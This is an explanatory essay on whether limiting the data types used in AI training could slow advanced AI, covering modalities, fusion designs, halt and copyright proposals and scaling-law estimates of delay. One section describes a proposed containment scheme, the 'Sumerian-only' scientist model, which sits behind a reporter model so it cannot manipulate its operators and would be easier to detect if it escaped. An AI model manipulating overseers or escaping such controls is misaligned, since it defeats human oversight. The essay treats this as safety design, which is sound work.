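# Could restricting the types of data used in training slow advanced AI?

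## What a data modality is and how AI training came to rest on text

A data modality is a type of data, such as text, images, video, speech or biological sequences like DNA. An AI model can learn from one modality or from several at once. A modality restriction is a rule that limits which modalities developers may train on. Such a rule could slow AI down because today's models get most of their abilities from data. A model trained without one modality might lack some abilities or acquire them later. Whether the rule would slow AI down depends on which modality it restricts and on what "slow" means.

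### One sentence in three forms

The sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain." takes up 49 bytes as plain text, one per character. Before training, a program splits it into about ten tokens. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes tokens as short chunks of text, such as common words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. Each token is an entry in a fixed list called the model's vocabulary.

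The same sentence takes about three seconds to read aloud. A recording with 16,000 measurements per second, a common rate for speech, and two bytes per measurement takes up 96,000 bytes, nearly two thousand times as much as the text. Some of the extra data carries information that the text lacks. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* (2026) gives tone of voice as an example of what is lost when software turns audio into words.

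A photograph of the page is converted into tokens differently from its text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), a study from Meta and the University of Oxford, uses pictures of 224 by 224 pixels in its standard setup. A vision encoder (a network that turns images into numbers) divides each picture into a grid of 16 by 16 squares and produces one token for each square, 256 in all. The number of tokens depends on the size of the picture and not on how much writing is in it, so a photograph of a page that holds only one ten-token sentence still becomes 256 tokens. Each of these tokens is a long row of numbers that describes one square, rather than an entry in a list as a text token is, so the model has to learn to read before it can learn anything from what the sentence says.

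Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of data. With text, it predicts the next token. Given "Water boils at a lower temperature on a", the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary, and it incurs a penalty, the loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next. If "mountain" had a probability of one quarter, the loss is 1.39; at nine tenths it is only 0.11. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to shrink the total. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, write it as

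L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the token at position i and the sum runs over the whole text. Researchers often report the result as perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it had to pick among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model produces several answers to the same request, people or programs score them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. According to Anthropic, human reviewers judge the answers on quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Much of the training material at this stage is the model's own output, so a rule about which data developers may collect affects it only indirectly.

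### Why text came first

The same method can train a network to predict sound or pictures, and the internet has plenty of both. But text had several advantages that reinforced each other.

The cost of training rises with the number of tokens, and the example above shows that text can express a statement in very few. That comparison favors text because the content was verbal to begin with, and a photograph of the mountain itself contains much that no sentence does. Text is also plentiful, since people had already written it for their own purposes and put it where software could collect it. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a pretraining corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents such as scientific papers.

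Text also has a fixed list of possible tokens, because writing is already made of symbols. The model can give every token on the list, about 128,000 in DeepSeek-V4's case, an exact probability of coming next, and the loss formula applies directly. Patches of a photograph have no such list, so engineers have to either build one, by sorting patches into a limited set of codes, or use a different training task. Tong and colleagues take the second approach, mixing random noise into the numbers that represent an image and training the model to remove it.

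The content of text probably matters most. People have used writing to record facts, proofs, arguments, instructions and computer programs, and a model that predicts such material well has to pick up some of the knowledge and reasoning in it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) gave early evidence of this with GPT-3, OpenAI's text-only model. Without being able to look anything up, GPT-3 correctly answered 64.3% of a set of trivia questions with no worked examples in its input, and 71.2% with several. It could also do three-digit arithmetic and use a made-up word in a sentence after seeing its definition once. The researchers gave it every task in words, with no further training. Text was therefore both the training material and the way to tell the model what to do, which made one model usable for almost any task a person could describe.

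Tong and colleagues call text "a lossy compression of reality" that misses much of the physics, geometry and causality of the physical world. They add that good text is finite and close to running out. Both points motivate their own program of training on vision, and for the second they cite the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever but give no count of their own. If text does run short, other modalities will be more valuable to developers than they were in 2020, and a rule against using them will be a greater burden on them.

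### From text alone to several modalities

Before about 2018, most language systems had a separate design for each task. With transformers, the type of neural network behind almost all current language models, developers could pretrain one network on general text and then adjust it, although each new task still required thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples. According to Brown and colleagues, the largest networks grew from 100 million parameters to 1.5 billion, then 17 billion, and then 175 billion with GPT-3. The training text also became more varied. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-1 on books, GPT-2 on web pages, and GPT-3 on web pages, Wikipedia and books. GPT-3 needed only a few examples in its input, typically 10 to 100, instead of a labeled dataset for each task. It still did poorly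 on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

Once good language models existed, the cheap way to make one handle pictures was to connect it to a separately built vision encoder, an approach called late fusion. The encoder converts the picture into rows of numbers, and a small network called a projector converts those into a form the language model can take as input. The already trained language model, called the language backbone, then processes them alongside the words of the question. An, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling*, write the arrangement as G(LLM({Pᵢ(Eᵢ(mᵢ))})), where mᵢ is the input in one modality, Eᵢ its encoder, Pᵢ its projector, LLM the backbone and G the component that produces the output. In many early systems the developers froze the backbone, so training on pictures changed only the parts around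 it.

The weakness of late fusion is that the backbone learns its representations before it is trained on images, so the visual signal has to fit them. Early fusion avoids this by training on several modalities from the start, with text and image tokens in the same sequences. *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks* names OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5, both from 2024, as models that handle text, audio and video in this integrated way.

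Papers define early and late fusion differently. An and colleagues sort models by architecture and include a middle category, mid-fusion, for models that keep separate encoders but feed the results deep into a shared network. They put the Chinese models Qwen3-VL and Kimi K2.5 in this category. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* lists Qwen3-VL under late fusion and Kimi K2.5 under early fusion, because it classifies models by when images are introduced in training. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) classifies them by whether modalities interact inside the network's internal layers or only at a final stage. Timing is what matters for a question about training data, so here late fusion means attaching a modality to a finished language model, and early fusion means including it from the beginning of pretraining.

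The newest designs also produce images, and some produce sound or video. Early unified models, such as Chameleon in 2024, turned pictures into codes from a fixed list so that the network could predict them like words. Transfusion, from the same year, kept next-token prediction for text but generated images by removing noise, all in one transformer. *Visual Generation in the New Era* describes the trend as "decisively toward early fusion".

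That claim is about research designs, though, and developers still usually start from text. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* notes that most unified models start as a pretrained language model, which their developers then adapt. Some models are still text-only. NVIDIA, which hosts DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek-V4, lists text as the model's only data modality.

### What recent models train on

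European rules now require developers to publish the size of their training data for each modality, in broad ranges that protect trade secrets, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, and marks video and audio "Not applicable". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), released in September, reports the same ranges for text and images, plus more than a million hours each of audio and video.

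The ranges have no upper end, so nobody can use them to work out each modality's share of the training. Further down the form, OpenAI describes the corpus as one designed for "a text-output model" and says that audio and video went in partly as transcripts, captions and other descriptions, so some of the hours counted reached the model as text. Modalities also overlap in other developers' training data. Anthropic lists speech-to-text models among the sources of its synthetic data (training data that a model or program produces), even though it counts no audio in its summary. Google's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* describes a model that generates video and was trained on audio and video with text captions at several levels of detail.

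### Three policies that are easy to confuse

"Restricting modalities" can mean at least three rules, and evidence about one is often of little use in judging another. A text restriction bars or caps text and leaves pictures, sound and video available. A text-only rule restricts everything except text. A narrow restriction removes one specialized type of data, such as biological sequences, and leaves most ordinary training data alone. The table applies each rule, in its strictest form, to the declared training data of three models from 2026.

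| Rule | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text restriction | Loses everything | Keeps only images | Keeps images, audio and video, but not their transcripts or captions |
| Text-only rule | Loses nothing | Loses images | Loses images, audio and video; transcripts and captions might stay |
| Narrow restriction on biological sequences | No such data declared | No such data declared | No such data declared |

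The bottom row needs a caution because Anthropic's and OpenAI's models may have seen gene sequences, even though both companies marked the line for other modalities on the European form as not applicable. Scientists write DNA as strings of the letters A, C, G and T, and any such string on a web page or in a scientific paper would probably count as text. A narrow restriction may therefore have to exclude some of the data within a modality, while the other two rules can at least try to follow the boundaries between modalities.

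"Slow" is just as ambiguous. Here, delay means the extra time before AI reaches a stated capability, compared with a world that has no restriction. The answer depends on the capability. Someone worried about AI that can do most intellectual work wants to delay general capability, while someone worried about engineered viruses may want to delay only one dangerous capability. A rule could also delay physical skills, such as those a robot needs to fold laundry or repair a pump, without delaying software that writes code and proves theorems. A rule that allows training only on text seems better suited to delaying physical skills than general capability, because of what text leaves out about the physical world. Restricting text itself seems a more direct way to delay general capability. These are guesses from the nature of the data, which experiments may or may not support.

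### The two quantities that decide the answer

How long a rule delays a capability depends on how much of that capability the missing modality supplies and how hard that modality is to replace. The delay is long only if the modality supplies a lot and is hard to replace. If pictures contribute little to mathematical ability, a ban on pictures will barely delay it, however hard they are to replace. If they contribute a great deal but captions do nearly as well, the delay is again short.

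Finished products are a poor guide to how much a modality contributes. When a developer adds vision to a language backbone, the resulting model combines what it learns from images with what the backbone had already learned, and Tong and colleagues point out that the two are hard to separate. For that reason, they trained their own models from scratch on text and vision together. A modality's contribution can also change over time, as it would if good text ran out.

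How hard it is to replace restricted data depends on how much of its content exists in another form. A recorded lecture is mostly words, which speech recognition software can recover cheaply, so a rule against training on audio would remove less information than one might expect from the hours of recordings excluded. A video of a cook's hands is harder to replace because hardly anyone has written down what the fingers do.

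Other modalities can also carry text. If a rule barred text files but allowed photographs of pages, the sentence about the mountain would take up 256 tokens instead of ten, about 25 times as many, and the model would have to learn to read text in images. Photographing a full page would narrow the gap because many sentences would share the image's tokens, although small print needs a larger image to be legible. If the rule also let developers run character recognition software on the photographs and train on the output, their only added burden would be running that software.

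## Who has proposed restricting training data, and what they expect from it

Hardly anyone has proposed slowing AI by restricting the types of data used in training, such as text or images. Eliezer Yudkowsky came closest in 2023, when he suggested that a worldwide halt might exempt biology AI that had never been trained on internet text, though he would readily give up this exception. Most proposals to restrict training data are about who owns the data or who agreed to its use, and they would apply to a novel and a photograph alike. The main proposals to halt advanced AI define what they ban by computing power or capability.

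### Yudkowsky's exception for biology

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called in *Time* magazine in March 2023 for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs, including those by governments and militaries. An open letter had just asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, which he thought was far too short. He proposed that states shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips on which developers train AI), track every GPU sold and cap the compute for any training run. They would lower the cap as training methods became more efficient and would have to be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

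All of the slowing in this plan comes from limits on chips and compute, and data comes up only in an exception. Yudkowsky said that if he had unlimited freedom to write the laws, he might exempt AI trained solely to solve problems in biology and biotechnology, provided that it was "not trained on text from the internet" and stayed below the level at which it would start to talk or plan. He evidently did not expect the data condition to be enough by itself, since he also limited the AI's purpose and capability.

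Yudkowsky's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, recorded the day after the article appeared, helps explain why he singled out text. He argued that a model learning to predict internet text has to work out quickly what sort of person is writing and what that person will say next. Along the way it memorizes facts, learns languages and becomes able to switch from imitating one person to another. The people it predicts make plans, examine their own thinking and try to persuade each other, so predicting them accurately requires the same kinds of capabilities. Yudkowsky did not trust that a smarter model would use those capabilities only for imitation, though he conceded that the argument was not airtight. This reasoning does not apply to a model that learns from protein or DNA sequences, because it is not predicting people.

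In the same interview, Patel asked what people would do with the years gained by a moratorium. Yudkowsky did not expect researchers to solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, within a few years. He had more hope for making people smarter, which he thought had some chance of going well, and the exception would allow biology AI that might help with that. But he wrote in *Time* that he would drop the exception immediately if it complicated the case for a shutdown even slightly.

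The exception restricts text only for the few models he would still allow, which is nearly the reverse of a narrow restriction on biological sequences. It reflects his judgment about which AI might be safe enough to permit. He had no need to consider how long general-purpose AI would take to advance without text, because he wanted to stop general-purpose training altogether.

### Licenses and consent

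The idea of slowing AI through its supply of data is slightly older. In 2022 a user of an online forum about AI risk asked whether people worried about AI should push for a law requiring developers to license their training data. Developers of language models were using a great deal of unlicensed material. The user reasoned that if they needed permission for all of it, they would have much less to train on and their models would be less capable. The user suggested financing a lawsuit by artists against OpenAI over its image generator, DALL·E 2, much as the investor Peter Thiel had financed a case against the media company Gawker, because a well-funded case would be more likely to set a precedent. The user's main target was language models, so a lawsuit over images would help only because a copyright precedent could carry over to text.

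Other users raised several objections. One doubted that existing American law would help, because training uses a text or image only to make slight changes to a huge matrix of numbers, which a court might well regard as fair use. This user thought supporters should work for new regulation instead, and should consider that it would benefit giant companies that can afford licenses and places with little respect for the law. Another pointed out that most of the training data comes from the internet, so enforcement would mean monitoring everyone's internet use for scraping (the automated copying of web pages). A third objected on principle that people who want to ban such models should say so instead of doing it indirectly. Another worry was that a shortage of data would push developers toward reinforcement learning agents, which need less of it and might be more dangerous.

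The point about giant companies is the strongest reason to doubt that a license requirement would delay advanced AI, because a developer that pays for the licenses loses no training material. The requirement would work more like a ban where owners refuse to sell, or where there are too many of them to ask. A developer could negotiate with a few hundred publishers for their archives but hardly with every person who ever wrote a product review. Developers would therefore lose mostly scattered, informal web text, and the effect on capability would depend on how much models learn from it.

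In 2022, a newcomer to the field asked whether laws could require anyone who scrapes the internet to leave out data from people who had refused permission. The newcomer conceded that few people might refuse, but suggested that leaving out their data, or removing it afterwards, could be burdensome enough to delay AI development somewhat. Someone replied that Europeans whose names an AI system has learned could also use the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, to ask what a company stores about them and then demand that the company delete it.

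Here almost all the data would still be available, and the delay would come from the work of complying with refusals. That seems unlikely to slow development much, because a company that has built software to exclude refused data can reuse it for its next model. Removing a person's data from a finished model is harder, because training has spread the data's influence across the model's parameters, but a company could instead leave the data out in its next planned retraining.

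### Buying time, and an alliance with creators

A later forum comment made the fullest case for a consent rule as a safety measure. The commenter wanted legislators to outlaw training on copyrighted data without the owner's permission. The commenter argued that owners could then set a price for their data, which would spread some of the profits from AI among the people whose work it depends on, and that workers in an industry could organize to withhold their data and so slow or prevent its automation. The commenter also expected the smaller supply of data to slow AI development, which would leave more time for technical safety work and governance.

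In response to the worry about reinforcement learning, the author argued that models pretrained on human data were clearly the most promising approach for the next few years, and that agents trained by reward alone would not catch up quickly even if data became scarce. This may well be right about agents trained from scratch. It is less reassuring about current practice, because a developer that already has a capable pretrained model could keep improving it with reinforcement learning under a consent rule.

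The comment also noted that OpenAI had asked American policymakers not to burden AI with copyright restrictions, as one would expect of a company that maximizes profit. This request is some evidence that a consent rule would be expensive for developers, but weaker evidence that it would cause a delay, since companies also lobby against costs they could easily pay.

In 2023 another forum user proposed acting on the idea by funding creators' lawsuits. The user argued that new laws might take a year or two, while existing laws on copyright, personal data and child abuse material already covered much of what developers were doing. Creators had filed six class actions in the United States but none in the European Union, where the user thought the case was stronger because a 2019 directive limits commercial text and data mining. The plan followed the example of the Sierra Club, an American environmental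 group that had sued one coal plant after another over whatever violations it could find. The user suggested that if the creators' lawsuits worked, others could follow over labor conditions, product safety and pollution.

Some readers saw no point in lawsuits whose real aim was something other than preventing extinction. One supporter compared the situation to an environmental group that wants to stop a coal plant because of its carbon emissions, while people living nearby are suing because the plant would ruin their view. The supporter argued that the group should help them, because lawsuits cost the developer money and delay the project, and some projects never recover.

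A critic of the plan observed that royalties, or a basic income for people who lose work to AI, might satisfy most creators without reducing the risk from advanced AI. The plan's author replied that creators also want to be asked, and that many want no large models reproducing their work at all. How long the alliance would last probably depends on whether creators care more about compensation or about these other demands.

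Participants also objected on practical grounds that lawsuits are slow, that developers can appeal for years, and that a lost case can set a precedent that helps the developers. One participant expected the lawsuits to be a minor nuisance that would alienate sympathetic people inside AI companies. One participant thought a decent chatbot could learn from licensed textbooks alone, but doubted that it would match ChatGPT's range, since it would never have learned the patterns of news or social situations. That depends on how hard the lost text would be to replace, which experiments can test better than a forum discussion can.

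### Bans on copyrighted material

At least one campaign group, PauseAI, has proposed a ban on training AI systems on copyrighted material. PauseAI (2024) listed the ban among "other measures that effectively slow down", and PauseAI (2025) kept it in the following February's version. The group expected the ban to help with copyright, slow the growth of inequality and slow progress toward superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), but did not estimate by how much. The ban is secondary to the group's main demand, an international pause on training the most powerful general systems. In 2026 PauseAI described its public demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, anchored in a binding treaty.

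Politicians have proposed much the same rule for a different purpose. In July 2025 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to "bar AI companies from stealing and training on copyright works", according to Complete Music Update's *US Senators propose new law* (2025). Hawley had accused AI companies of the largest theft of intellectual property in American history. His objection would presumably not apply to a company that paid for everything it used.

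Copyright-based rules affect every ordinary modality, because copyright protects most recent photographs, films and recordings as well as most recent writing. A strict ban would remove a large part of each, leaving old books, old films, US government documents, and whatever people have released for free use. It would therefore have much of the same effect as a restriction on text. Natural DNA sequences, which have no author, would probably remain available, so the ban would have almost none of the effect of a narrow restriction on biological sequences. It would also have little in common with a rule allowing only text, which would leave every copyrighted novel in the training data.

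A rule that allows licensed use is even milder. The forum proposals would let a developer regain the full corpus by buying licenses. PauseAI's measure sounds similar, but its wording has no exception for licensed data.

### A scientist that knows only Sumerian

In *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus*, Variengien (2024) proposed restricting which text an AI is trained on. The aim is an AI that people can use only in one narrow field, such as designing medicines, even if it is capable of more.

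Developers would translate a large scientific corpus into Sumerian, a language that died out about 4,000 years ago, and train a "scientist" model only on that translation. They would keep this model in a secure environment. A second, less capable model, the "reporter", would translate the scientist's output into English only when it concerned medical research. Human operators could reach the scientist only through the reporter.

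Variengien expects two benefits. First, the scientist could not manipulate its operators directly, because it would have to trick the reporter into passing on its message. Second, if the scientist escaped, it would have more trouble manipulating people online and would leave traces. Any Sumerian on the internet outside the study of ancient texts would look suspicious, and even the scientist's English might show signs of translation.

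Variengien's proposal has the same motive as Yudkowsky's exception, which is to get scientific help from an AI that cannot influence people. But Yudkowsky would withhold internet text, whereas Variengien would keep the scientific text and change only its language, so the model would still learn the chemistry, biology and reasoning in the papers. Translating the corpus would take some time, but after that the proposal would limit people's use of the model much more than the model's capabilities. It also would not delay developers who chose not to adopt it.

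### How the halt proposals define what they ban

If restricting data types were a natural way to stop advanced AI, one would expect proposals to stop it to include such restrictions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, is the most detailed of these proposals. It contains a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill with a similar aim. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to demand an outright ban on superintelligence (*Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The bill's definitions come from Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The table compares both proposals with PauseAI's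 main demand of 2024. "Operations" are the individual calculations in a training run.

| Proposal | What it would ban or pause | What it would do about training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and colleagues | New training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models above 10²³ | Inspectors see all of it for runs above 10²² |
| Sanders and Casar | AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Nothing specified |
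| PauseAI | Models with more than 10¹² parameters, more than 10²⁵ operations, or expected capabilities beyond GPT-4's | Separate ban on copyrighted material |

None of the three proposals sets limits based on the type of training data. Under the MIRI draft, a model trained on text and a model trained on video face the same limit if they use the same amount of compute. Sanders and Casar would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place, and would set penalties of up to 20 years in prison. An earlier draft bill, which Bernie Sanders's Senate office (2026) published in March, would halt the construction of new AI data centers.

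MIRI writes that it would prefer to limit capabilities directly but chose compute because nobody can know what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late. The definition in the Sanders bill has the same difficulty. Compute can be defined and limited in advance. It also depends on chips, which come from a handful of companies. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft gives this as the reason to control hardware first, since software is much harder to monitor. Data is like software in this respect, because anyone with a disk can copy it.

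But the effect of a compute limit depends partly on training data. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Better training data accounts for some of this progress. After two years at that rate, a training run at the limit of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what used to take 9 × 10²⁴. That is about twice the 4 × 10²⁴ operations they give for DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model from early 2025. MIRI admits that the limit is a gamble that 10²⁴ operations are too few for superintelligence with the algorithms and data quality available before the treaty.

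For that reason, the draft restricts some work on data. Its list of methods for creating advanced models includes "data curation" and "data generation", and any run above 10²² operations may use only approved methods. A new technique for selecting web pages or producing synthetic text could therefore be prohibited, even though the pages themselves would remain available to everyone.

The draft would also let an international technical body permit training above the main limit for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that it considered safe. Scher and colleagues define these exceptions by purpose and attach no condition about internet text, so MIRI's approach is now far from its co-founder's sentence in *Time*.

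They also have more definite expectations than the people who want to restrict data. They want a halt that could last decades if necessary. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that an American-Chinese agreement without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. None of the data proposals includes a comparable estimate.

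One suggestion in the online discussion of the MIRI draft came close to a restriction on text data. The draft restricts research that would advance general-purpose AI, and a reader asked how anyone would decide which research that covers. The reader offered some ideas, calling them bad and meant only to prompt better ones. One was to require researchers to declare a specific task, such as predicting protein interactions or driving a car, but nothing as broad as predicting text. Developers pretrain language models to predict text, so the rule would work much like a text restriction, although it would regulate the task rather than the data. The MIRI team replied that it had no good answers yet about the details of the research restrictions, and that the suggestions seemed a reasonable first pass.

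## Calculating the delay from a loss of training data

Researchers have measured enough to attempt an estimate of the delay from a partial restriction on text. If a rule removed half of a developer's text, the delay would probably be a few weeks at most, because the developer could train twice on the rest. Removing nine tenths might cause a delay of between five months and a little over a year. Both estimates rest on two doubtful assumptions, that the rule removes text at random and that a model's abilities depend only on pretraining.

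### From missing text to prediction error

The calculation starts with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and its training data. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the usual version in 2022, and Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, write it as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on text the model has not seen, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because no model can predict every next word with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, then choose the constants that best fit the results.

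A bigger model can make up for missing data only up to a point. However large N becomes, the loss stays above E + B/D^β. If β is 0.3, for example, halving the text increases the data term by 23%, and cutting the text to a tenth doubles it. DeepMind's Chinchilla model is an example of how much data can matter in practice. With 70 billion parameters, it outperformed the company's earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher using a similar amount of training compute, because DeepMind trained it on four times as much data.

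The compute for a training run is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of model parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Developers get the lowest loss for their compute by increasing N and D in about equal proportion, so a developer with four times the compute would ideally double both. A limit on text therefore constrains developers more as they get more chips.

### What repetition recovers

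Until recently most developers of large language models trained on each piece of text only once. A developer with too little text can go through it several times, and Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 8.7 billion parameters, to find out what the extra passes are worth. They replaced D in the scaling law with effective data, the amount of fresh text that would teach the model as much:

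D' = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repetitions after the first pass. R* is a constant, fitted at about 15.4, that describes how slowly repeated text loses its value. The second pass is worth 97% as much as fresh text, and each later pass is worth about 94% as much as the one before it, so the tenth is worth 58% as much as fresh text.

Suppose a rule removes half of a developer's text and the developer uses the rest twice, so that the compute stays the same. Then U is 0.5 of the original corpus and R is 1, and

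D' = 0.5 + 0.5 × 15.4 × (1 − e^(−1/15.4)) ≈ 0.98

The developer has lost half the text but only about 2% of the effective data. If the rule removes nine tenths of the text and the developer uses the rest ten times, U is 0.1 and R is 9, which makes D' about 0.78. By the same formula, the developer could recover the missing 22% by making about 14.5 passes over the remaining text, which would take 45% more compute than training on the full corpus for a model of the same size.

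Extra passes can only help so much, though, because D' approaches U × (1 + R*), or 16.4 times the unique text, as R grows. In this model, no number of passes can make up for a rule that removes more than about 94% of the text.

The formula agrees well with the experiments for small numbers of passes. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained their largest model for four passes over 44 billion tokens, its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion. They also found no significant difference on 19 language tasks for up to about four passes. But the formula predicted too low a loss for models trained for many more passes, such as 44, where the loss began to rise partway through training.

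### A less favorable test from 2026

In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained models of each size on various amounts of fresh text, without repeating any, so that they could look up how much fresh text would have produced the same loss as any repeated run. They then divided the gain from repetition, measured in fresh tokens, by the number of repeated tokens to get the average value of each one. A value of 1 means a repeated token was as good as a fresh one, and 0 means it was worthless.

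On a second pass, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. If a rule removed half the text, two passes over the rest would therefore be worth 94% to 101% of the original data, close to the 98% from the older formula. The two estimates differ more for larger cuts. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones after about four or five passes when training used up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio tested. At that ratio, ten passes over a tenth of the text would be worth 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 55% of the original, compared with 78% under the older formula, and they would be worth less with fewer tokens per parameter.

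Chai and Xiong also found that repeating text too many times can make a model worse, which the older formula does not allow for. About a quarter of the repeated runs they could check ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. The harm was greater for larger models when the amount of unique text stayed the same. With a billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to four for one with 2 billion. So a fixed supply of text would limit how large a model is worth training, and beyond that size a developer training in the same way would gain nothing from extra compute.

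Developers might be able to learn more from limited data by changing how they train. Muennighoff and colleagues got their best results on 100 million unique tokens with about 20 to 60 times the usual number of both parameters and passes, far more repetition than Chai and Xiong found useful. They also expected regularization (techniques that stop a model from memorizing its training data) to keep the loss from rising. Chai and Xiong used one training method throughout, but they cite several other studies from 2026 in which regularization, data augmentation (training on altered copies) and combining several models changed how much could be learned from a fixed corpus. Their 55% is therefore better read as the result of ordinary training than as a limit on what a developer facing a real shortage could do.

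### From effective data to months

Calculating the delay requires knowing how quickly developers learn to do more with the same data. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that can serve as a rough guide: the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, and the two grow about equally in a well-balanced run, so the data needed would fall by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of three) each year. This assumes that progress reduces data and model size equally, but the estimate covers every kind of progress and does not separate the two.

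If d is the effective data as a fraction of the original, the delay in months is 12 × ln(1/d) / ln(1.73). The table assumes that the developer makes up for the lost data by making more passes over the remaining data, using the same compute. In measurements on models with 59 million to 1 billion parameters, four passes over the same text were worth between 0.59 and 0.81 as much as an equal amount of fresh text.

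| Text removed | Passes over the rest | Effective data, 2023 formula | Delay | Effective data, from Chai and Xiong's measurements | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half | 2 | 98% | 11 days | 94% to 101% | None to 6 weeks |
| Three quarters | 4 | 93% | 7 weeks | 69% to 86% | 3 to 8 months |
| Nine tenths | 10 | 78% | 5 months | 55% at best | 13 months or more |
| 99% | 100 | 16% | 3.3 years | Not measured | Unknown |

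Delay grows slowly at first and then quickly as more text is restricted. Restricting half the text has almost no effect, while the formula gives years of delay for the last row, even though it overstates the value of heavily repeated data. A restriction would have to cover nearly all text to slow AI by reducing quantity alone.

If progress has become faster, the delays are shorter. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's conclusion that the company's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If data efficiency also improved twice as fast, every delay in the table would halve.

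A public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible suggests an even higher rate. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, volunteers have cut the training time 33-fold since May 2024, from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. But the competition was based on training time, and software that makes better use of the same chip shortens training without reducing the amount of data needed.

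Results on small models may also fail to carry over to large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) notes that some improvements help little or even do harm in small training runs and become valuable only in large ones. The experiments on repetition are also limited by their small scale. Their largest model had 8.7 billion parameters, and Muennighoff and colleagues trained on at most 900 billion tokens, while DeepSeek-V4's corpus has more than 32 trillion.

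The table covers a rule that removes a fixed share of the text. A rule that capped the amount of text at today's level would cause no delay at first, but the delay would grow over time. If developers would otherwise have doubled their text every year, the cap would amount to a 50% cut after one year and a 94% cut after four, which is about the point where repeating text can no longer make up for the loss. Whether developers could have doubled their text four times depends on how much text exists.

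### How much data there is

Muennighoff and colleagues report that Villalobos and colleagues once estimated that developers would run out of high-quality English text by 2024. In 2024, Villalobos's group at the research organization Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. DeepSeek-V4's corpus is about a tenth of the central estimate. A rule that removed nine tenths of all public text at random would still leave about 30 trillion tokens, nearly enough to train such a model without repetition. The rule would leave little room for growth, but even without it developers could double that corpus only about three times before reaching the central estimate.

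Real rules would remove particular kinds of text, not a random sample. A ban on copyrighted material, for example, would remove most recent books, journalism and scientific papers and leave a good deal of less useful material. The scaling law counts every token the same, but the quality of the text also matters. Muennighoff and colleagues kept only the quarter of their text that a model trained on Wikipedia could predict most easily. Training on that quarter for nearly two passes gave better results on language tasks than training on the full text. Losing that quarter could therefore cause a much longer delay than the few days or weeks estimated in the table.

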